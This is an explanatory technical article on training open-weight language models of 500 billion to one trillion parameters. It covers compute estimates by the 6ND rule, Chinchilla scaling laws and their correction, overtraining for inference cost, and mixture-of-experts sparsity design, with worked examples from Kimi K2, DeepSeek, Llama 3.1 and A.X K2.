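# Training open-weight language models of 500 billion to one trillion parameters: compute, data and cost

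## Parameters, tokens and compute, and how large open-weight models have become

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules written by people. These numbers start out random, and training software adjusts them step by step until the predictions are good. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their parameters private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish theirs, and these models are called open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

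A team building an open-weight model of 500 billion to one trillion parameters has to fix most of the design before the main training run begins. Nearly every choice trades off the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of arithmetic that training takes. The amount of arithmetic can be estimated from the other two with a simple rule, which is accurate enough to check most published figures about the size of a training run.

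Developers measure text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A separate piece of software, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build their own tokenizers, so their token counts may differ by 20% even when they use the same amount of text. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with a particular emphasis on Korean, states that the model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and that every other tokenizer in its comparison would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Motif's tokenizer produces fewer tokens because its vocabulary includes "superword" tokens, which cover several words at once.

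Pre-training is the first stage and usually the longest. The model processes trillions of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it does:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ln p_i$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, compares candidate designs at a loss of 1.5. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, about the same as guessing among four or five equally likely tokens.

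Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one method. The researchers trained a specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics or coding. They fine-tuned the base model on good examples and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are updated based on a score for each attempt. They then trained a single final model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model had generated.

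A developer can also return to post-training long after the base model is finished. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2% without a new pre-training run.

### What an open-weight release includes

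A user who has a model's parameters can run the model and continue its training. Repeating the original training run also requires the data and the training code, and developers rarely publish the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. Some complete releases do exist, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published parameters, data and training code together. But for models of 500 billion to one trillion parameters, "open" nearly always means downloadable parameters and a technical report, and these reports vary in how much they disclose.

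Developers release the parameters under different terms. DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-V4 under the permissive MIT license, and *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced the French company Mistral AI's models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. Kimi K3 has its own license. Both DeepSeek and Mistral AI released the base model alongside the post-trained one, which matters to anyone who wants to do the post-training differently. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers only the post-trained version of Qwen3.8 for download. That version handles only text, while the hosted product built on the same model also accepts images.

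### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and that part varies between tokens, so its size is given as two figures. Total parameters determine how much memory the model takes up, and active parameters, those used to process one token, determine how much arithmetic each token requires.

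A model can have many more parameters in total than it uses on each token, as two models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) show. (This family is separate from Kimi K2.) One is dense and has 34.8 billion parameters in total, and the other is an MoE with 37.4 billion. Excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, the dense model uses 32.2 billion parameters on each token and the MoE uses 4.7 billion. The two models take up nearly the same memory, but the MoE needs only about a seventh of the arithmetic per token.

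All the models discussed here are transformers or close variants, built from a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. An MoE design saves compute in the feed-forward part. It replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

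Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each such layer. A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, and the router has a list of the same length for each expert. To score an expert, the router multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The eight experts with the highest affinity scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores. It also adds the output of one shared expert, which processes every token. The other 376 experts do no computation for this token. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

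The router's parameters are trained along with the rest of the model's, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Instead of a learned router, the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 use a fixed formula that maps each token in the vocabulary to its experts without any scoring.

The dimensions in the *Kimi K2* report are enough to rebuild its headline numbers. One expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, which makes 44 million parameters. The model has 384 of these in each of 60 layers (a 61st layer is dense), and

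$$44 \text{ million} \times 384 \times 60 \approx 1.01 \text{ trillion},$$

which is almost the whole of its 1.04 trillion parameters. A single token passes through nine experts per layer, counting the shared one, or 540 in all. These hold about 24 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active total to 32.6 billion, or 3% of the model. Moonshot AI chose this extreme ratio because its experiments showed that adding experts lowered the loss even with active parameters held fixed.

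### The 6 × parameters × tokens rule

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nearly all the FLOPs in training come from multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters, so counting the FLOPs in one such multiplication and scaling up gives an estimate of the total.

A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $mn$ parameters. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it computes $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the computation takes $2mn$ FLOPs, or two per parameter.

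The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. It runs through the layers in reverse, and it arrives at this matrix with a list $g$ that records how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of $y$. Two calculations follow:

- $W^{\top} g$ gives the response of the loss to changes in $x$. The layer underneath needs this in order to do its own calculation.
- $g x^{\top}$, added up over all the tokens in a batch, gives the response of the loss to changes in $W$ itself. The training software uses this to adjust the parameters.

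Both cost $2mn$ FLOPs, for the same reason as before. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOPs per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, and training takes six in total for every token. With $N$ for the parameters and $D$ for the tokens, total compute is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

In an MoE model, $N$ must count only the active parameters, because an expert that the router doesn't select for a token does no computation for it in the forward pass and receives no gradient from it in the backward pass.

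Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Rounding its active parameters to 32 billion gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

One chip that sustained $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second would need about 95 years for this. A dense model with the same total parameters and the same data would need 32 times as much compute, close to $10^{26}$ FLOPs.

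The $6ND$ rule omits the work attention does when it compares a token with the tokens before it, because that step multiplies lists of numbers by each other and uses no parameters. This omission is small for short stretches of text and enormous for long ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 has 37 billion, so by parameter count alone the newer model should need about a third more arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as much, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention. But pre-training mostly uses short stretches of text. All six *K2-Horizon* models did their main pre-training on stretches of 8,192 tokens, a length at which the rule is a decent approximation.

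It also covers only one pre-training run, excluding trial runs and post-training. These may add substantially to the total for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot AI's post gives no figure for them.

### Size since 2022

The table applies the rule to open-weight models, listed roughly in order of release. Where a token count is missing, the table gives the compute per trillion tokens, so a reader who knows the token count can calculate the total.

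| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 176 billion (dense) | 0.37 trillion | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
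| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | – | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ per trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ per trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.8 | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | – | $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ per trillion tokens |
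| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | – | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ per trillion tokens |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | – | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ per trillion tokens |

BLOOM came from BigScience, an international research collaboration, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. Developers of the largest open-weight models moved quickly from dense to sparse designs. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* dates Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, to July 2024 and DeepSeek-V3, a sparse one, to that December. Every later model in the table is an MoE that activates between 3% and 6% of its parameters.

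Total parameters grew sixteenfold between BLOOM and Kimi K3, but active parameters, the ones used on each token, fell. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token, fewer than BLOOM used in 2022 and about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B used. Headline parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run. Llama 3.1 405B is less than half as large as Kimi K2 and was trained on almost the same number of tokens, yet Meta used more than twelve times as much compute to train it. Among the models in the table that have a token count, it had the largest training run by a factor of four.

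The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the parameter count but no token count, so it is unclear whether the model took more compute to train than Llama. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was, the rule gives $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, a little over half of Llama's total. Matching Llama would take about 61 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but it might be feasible for a company willing to repeat or rewrite its data.

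The largest open-weight models now exceed the range of 500 billion to one trillion total parameters. Kimi K2 slightly exceeded one trillion in July 2025. A year later, Moonshot AI's launch post for the next generation, *Kimi K3* (2026), said that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months, but acknowledged that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models overall. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the release of the full weights on July 27. Qwen3.8 followed in August as Alibaba's first open model in its top "Max" class. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives its parameter counts.

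Growth in the size of the largest open-weight models seems to have paused since the summer. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in November that Kimi K3.1 Pro was available, but it is a post-trained Kimi K3 and is no larger. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen4-Max, also has 2.4 trillion parameters, and the company kept its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The table includes only a selection of models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with several other current open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

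Developers still train models with 500 billion to one trillion parameters. Mistral Large 3, now a year old, is in the middle of that range. A.X K2 is newer, with a technical report from August 2026, and is part of a South Korean government project to build domestic foundation models. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers started from the hardware they could count on, which was 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for roughly 70 days. That fixed the total number of FLOPs, and they then looked for the best model they could train with it.

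## Sizing a dense model for a given compute budget

A team that has fixed its compute budget, as the developers of A.X K2 did, still has to split it between parameters and tokens. For a dense model, training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, so doubling the parameters $N$ at a fixed $C$ halves the tokens $D$. A budget of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs can train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with one trillion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The two runs would finish with different losses. To estimate which loss would be lower, developers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs.

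### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 dense models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these exponents, each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and each doubling of the tokens cuts the third by about 18%.

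To find the best split for a fixed budget, substitute $D = C/(6N)$, which leaves $N$ as the only unknown:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

As $N$ grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the point where the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two exponents are similar, so the best split is roughly the one at which limited size and limited data add equal amounts of loss. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

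$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, both exponents of $C/6$ would be one half. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model would then have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters would be the same at every scale.

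Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that don't rely on this formula. In one, they found which of their runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. Both methods led to the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

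### Correcting the constants

The fitted formula gives a higher token count than the rule of thumb. For a model of one trillion parameters, the formula gives 94.1 trillion tokens, while the two direct methods give 21.2 trillion and 26.5 trillion.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the disagreement to a fitting error. They didn't have the data, so they recovered it from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. They then refitted the same formula to the 240 usable runs. The last two rows of the table apply the derivation above to each set of constants.

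| | Original fit (unrounded) | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best split at Gopher's compute ($5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs) | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Best split at Llama 3.1 405B's compute ($3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs) | 273 billion parameters, 23 trillion tokens | 619 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

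The corrected constants give a model very close to the real Chinchilla. The original software averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the search for the best constants stopped early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. Rounding added to the error, because printing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

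The correction matters a great deal for large models. Beyond 10 trillion tokens, more data could lower the loss by at most 0.037 under the corrected constants, compared with 0.081 under the original ones. Because extra tokens help less, more of the budget should go to parameters.

The 20-to-1 rule has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The formula itself may be replaced, however. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that changes how parameters and tokens interact. On one large set of runs, its errors were less than half those of the original formula when extrapolating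 in model size or in tokens, although the two were nearly equally accurate at the farthest extrapolation.

The evidence for about 20 tokens per parameter comes from runs far smaller than those for models of 500 billion to one trillion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that above $10^{26}$ FLOPs, their fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, this would put the best model size between 0.7 and 2.2 trillion parameters.

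### What 500 billion and one trillion parameters require

At 20 tokens per parameter, $D = 20N$, so the compute depends on the number of parameters alone:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2.$$

A dense model of 500 billion parameters needs 10 trillion tokens, and

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

A dense model of one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, and

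$$6 \times (10^{12}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

Doubling a dense model's size quadruples the training compute, because each token takes twice as much arithmetic and the optimal number of tokens also doubles. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11.0 trillion tokens and $3.43 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, and that one with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. They concluded that a trillion-parameter dense model is unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs.

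Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the best dense model for that budget would have only 158 billion parameters. A team with a similar budget that wants a trillion parameters in total therefore has to build a sparse model.

### The early giants were short of data

Several organizations trained dense models of more than 500 billion parameters, most of them before the Chinchilla results. A 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave them some reason to. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of this advice to Kaplan's team using the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves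 the parameters, and developers lower it as training proceeds.) Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be after a shorter run with its own schedule, so the experiments understated the benefit of training smaller models on a suitable amount of data.

The table shows how far three of these models departed from the 20-to-1 rule, with Llama 3.1 405B for comparison. The last column gives the dense model that would satisfy the rule with the same training compute.

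| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Same compute at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 145 billion |
| Tele-FLM-1T | 1,084 billion | 2.3 trillion over three stages | 2.1 | $9.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 88 billion |
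| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 562 billion |

Microsoft and Nvidia built the first of these, which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes as the largest model of its kind at the time. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data accounts for about 0.14 of the model's loss and limited size for 0.04. These estimates are rough because the formula fits poorly for runs with very few tokens per parameter. A direct comparison with Chinchilla also suggests that data limited the model more than size did. Chinchilla had less than a seventh of the parameters and used about two thirds of the compute, yet it scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests given to both models and trailed by only 0.2 percentage points on the fourth.

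Google trained PaLM, whose weights it never released, on 780 billion tokens, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of model designs. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter calls for almost fourteen times as much data.

Tele-FLM-1T is a stranger case. Its developers, a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom, knew about the Chinchilla results. As Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *52B to 1T*, the team wanted a trillion-parameter model but had very little compute. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 102 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, and then enlarged it to 1.08 trillion parameters.

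The method adds parameters without disturbing what the model has already learned. New layers start as copies of neighboring ones, and a mask initially cancels the effect of all the new parameters, so the enlarged model produces the same output as the smaller one. The training software then gradually lifts the mask.

At its full size, Tele-FLM-1T processed only 15.7 billion tokens, or one for every 69 parameters. Training at the two smaller sizes had used about 89% of the compute. Li and colleagues reported that the loss fell faster after each enlargement, which is encouraging. But they lacked the resources to compare the model with a trillion-parameter model trained from scratch, or even to run a full set of benchmarks, so it's unclear how much the last enlargement improved the model. The result shows that a team can grow a model to a trillion parameters without the training diverging, but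 it's weak evidence that doing so is a good use of compute.

### How Meta arrived at 405 billion parameters

Meta had a much larger budget, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, and didn't rely on the published constants. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to their own data, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes:

1. They chose a range of small compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and at each one trained several models between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. Within a budget, the larger models got fewer tokens.
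2. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model.
3. They fitted a power law to these lowest points, $D_{\text{opt}} = 0.29 \times C^{0.53}$, to predict the best number of tokens for any budget.
4. They extended this law to the full budget, 3,800 times larger than the largest of the small runs.

The result was a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, which is twice the usual ratio. An exponent above one half means that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a bend in their own results that suggested the same trend, but they left it out of their fit. The best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work by DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was better with higher-quality text.

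The extrapolation is so sensitive to the exponent that a difference of less than 0.01 changes the recommended model size by half. The constants printed in the paper give 10.5 trillion tokens at Meta's compute budget, which implies a model of about 605 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 reproduces the 16.55 trillion, so Meta presumably used a more precise value than it printed.

The choice of size matters less than this suggests. Meta's researchers noticed that the parabolas became flatter as the budget increased, so a moderate error in size would hardly affect the loss. Meta used this leeway to settle on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts the best model for Meta's budget at 619 billion parameters, but the loss it predicts for Meta's choice is only about 0.001 higher.

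Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design too, and chose a dense one because it expected the training to be more stable.

No developer seems to have released a larger dense model since, though an obscure one may exist. Tele-FLM-1T, from the same month, has more parameters but was trained with about a fortieth of the compute. Developers still publish much smaller dense models. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalog, includes a 27-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, dated November 2026.

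### Overtraining and the cost of use

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the model's use after training. A model with fewer parameters needs less computation for each token it reads or writes, so developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. This is known as overtraining.

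Some smaller models have been trained at much higher ratios than the 38.5 tokens per parameter of Llama 3.1 405B. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, or 481.5 per parameter according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added use to the calculation. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes two FLOPs per parameter, so the total over the model's lifetime is

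$$6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{use}}.$$

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* fixes a target loss and chooses the parameter count $N$ and number of training tokens $D_{\text{train}}$ that reach it with the least total compute for training and inference. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens at inference. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would cut total compute by 28%.

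These percentages rest on the original Chinchilla constants, so they are only approximate. But it's easy to repeat the exercise with the corrected ones at the scale of interest here. Suppose that a team wants the loss of a dense model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens in use before the smaller model saves compute |
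|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | $1.20 \times 10^{26}$ | – |
| 700 billion | 31 trillion | $1.31 \times 10^{26}$ | 18 trillion |
| 500 billion | 55 trillion | $1.65 \times 10^{26}$ | 45 trillion |

Removing 30% of the parameters adds only 9% to the training compute. A service that processed 100 billion tokens a day would save that much compute on inference in about six months. Halving the parameters is harder to justify, because it adds 38% to the training compute and needs 55 trillion tokens of training text, far more than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

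The smaller models break even sooner in money than in compute. A model generates text one token at a time, which can leave most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that hardware reaches 50% of its peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. Under these assumptions, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens in use takes 1.3% more compute than the model of equal quality that needs the least compute, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

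It is unclear how far overtraining can go. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, taking the smallest model to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others to at most 1,000, and the loss kept falling as they added data. However, when they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of going further. The last row of the table is at 110 tokens per parameter, so its 55 trillion tokens may be somewhat too few.

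A developer that publishes its weights won't bear the whole cost of use, since other companies and researchers will run the model on their own hardware. If it counts only its own traffic, it might reasonably choose a larger model than it would if it counted all use over the model's lifetime. But a larger model also costs outside users more to run, so a developer that wants many of them has a reason to overtrain a smaller one, even if its own service is small.

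## Choosing how sparse a mixture-of-experts model should be

A team that wants to train a trillion-parameter model on a budget like Kimi K2's has to build an MoE model and decide how many of its parameters to use for each token. Several groups have fitted scaling laws to guide this choice. Most agree that adding experts lowers the loss at a fixed amount of compute, but they disagree about how sparse the model should be, and most of their experiments were thousands of times smaller than a run like Kimi K2's.

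### The choices within each layer

The first choice is the number of active parameters. At a fixed compute budget, more active parameters mean fewer training tokens, as in a dense model, but the best balance is different. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted a scaling law to more than 280 small models. Under this law, the best dense model for a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOPs has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 88.6 billion tokens, while the best MoE with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 136.9 billion tokens. A team that switches from dense to sparse therefore needs more text for the same compute.

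The active parameters also include those used for attention. Moonshot AI used 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in Kimi K2, half as many as in DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% in experiments. With 128,000 tokens of context, doubling them would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83%.

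Adding experts increases the model's capacity but also the memory it needs. At Kimi K2's dimensions, one more expert in each of the 60 MoE layers adds 2.6 billion parameters.

The team also chooses how many experts each token uses. With the active parameters fixed, using more experts means making each one smaller. The router then has more combinations to choose from, but each token's data may have to travel to more chips. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports 446 experiments at Tencent, in which the loss was lowest with about seven active experts, whatever the size of the model. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 both use nine, counting the shared expert.

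A shared expert uses compute that could have gone to an expert chosen for each token. In exchange, the other experts don't each have to learn what all text has in common. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which the routed experts only need to learn what the shared ones don't. The measured effect is small. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced routed experts with shared ones while keeping the number of active experts constant. Having no shared expert was usually worse than having a few, and they recommend using one for large runs.

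Expert size is the last of these choices. Tian and colleagues measure it by granularity, which is higher for smaller experts:

$$G = \frac{2 \times \text{length of a token's list of numbers}}{\text{inner width of one expert}}.$$

For Kimi K2, $G = 2 \times 7{,}168 / 2{,}048 = 7$. The experiments varied $G$ from 2 to 16 by splitting the experts into more, smaller ones while keeping the arithmetic per token the same. As $G$ increased, the loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest when $G$ was between 8 and 12. Larger experts did better when the router spread tokens unevenly.

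### Keeping the experts equally busy

In the standard design, the router turns the score $s_m$ of each chosen expert into a weight,

$$g_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}},$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts. Nothing in this formula spreads tokens evenly. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on learns faster and attracts still more of them, while others hardly learn at all. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because chips with unpopular experts have to wait for the chip with the busiest one.

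SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained A.X K2 on about 64 million tokens per step. Each token used 8 of 256 routed experts, so the average expert received about 2 million tokens per step. The company tracked the load on the busiest expert with a measure called MaxVio, which is that expert's token count minus the average, divided by the average. If the busiest expert received 3 million tokens, MaxVio would be 0.5.

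*A.X K2 Technical Report* describes two corrections for uneven use of experts that work together. An auxiliary loss adds a penalty for uneven use to the ordinary loss, and an adjustable bias on each expert's selection score steers tokens toward underused experts.

The penalty and the bias both change which experts the router would otherwise choose, so a team wants to use as little of either as possible. For the earlier A.X K1, SK Telecom applied the penalty within each sequence of text. A passage about organic chemistry then had to use all the experts about equally, which works against specialization. For A.X K2, the company measured balance over a much larger batch, where chemistry and poetry can use different experts as long as total use is even. This penalty alone didn't lower MaxVio enough, so the company kept the bias as well.

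A.X K2 also divides its experts into eight groups, and a token may use experts from only four of them. Such a limit reduces how widely a token's data must be sent, but it can exclude an expert with a high score. Kimi K2 does not group its experts.

### Why Moonshot AI stopped at 384 experts

Moonshot AI tested different levels of sparsity before it settled on Kimi K2's design. In small training runs of very roughly $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs, every token used eight routed experts and one shared expert, and only the total number of experts changed. Sparsity, the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, ranged from 8 to 64, and the loss fell with every increase.

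The table gives the compute needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5, relative to the design Moonshot AI chose. The parameter counts are those Kimi K2 would have if only its number of experts changed.

| Experts per layer (8 used) | Sparsity | Total parameters | Relative compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 195 billion | 1.69 |
| 128 | 16 | 364 billion | 1.39 |
| 256 | 32 | 702 billion | 1.15 |
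| 384 | 48 | 1.04 trillion | 1.00 |

Each doubling of sparsity cut the compute by about 17%, but added more memory than the doubling before it. Going from 64 to 128 experts adds 169 billion parameters, while going from 256 to 384 adds 338 billion and saves only 13% of the compute. At one byte per parameter, those 338 billion parameters would fill more than four 80-gigabyte chips for every copy of the model.

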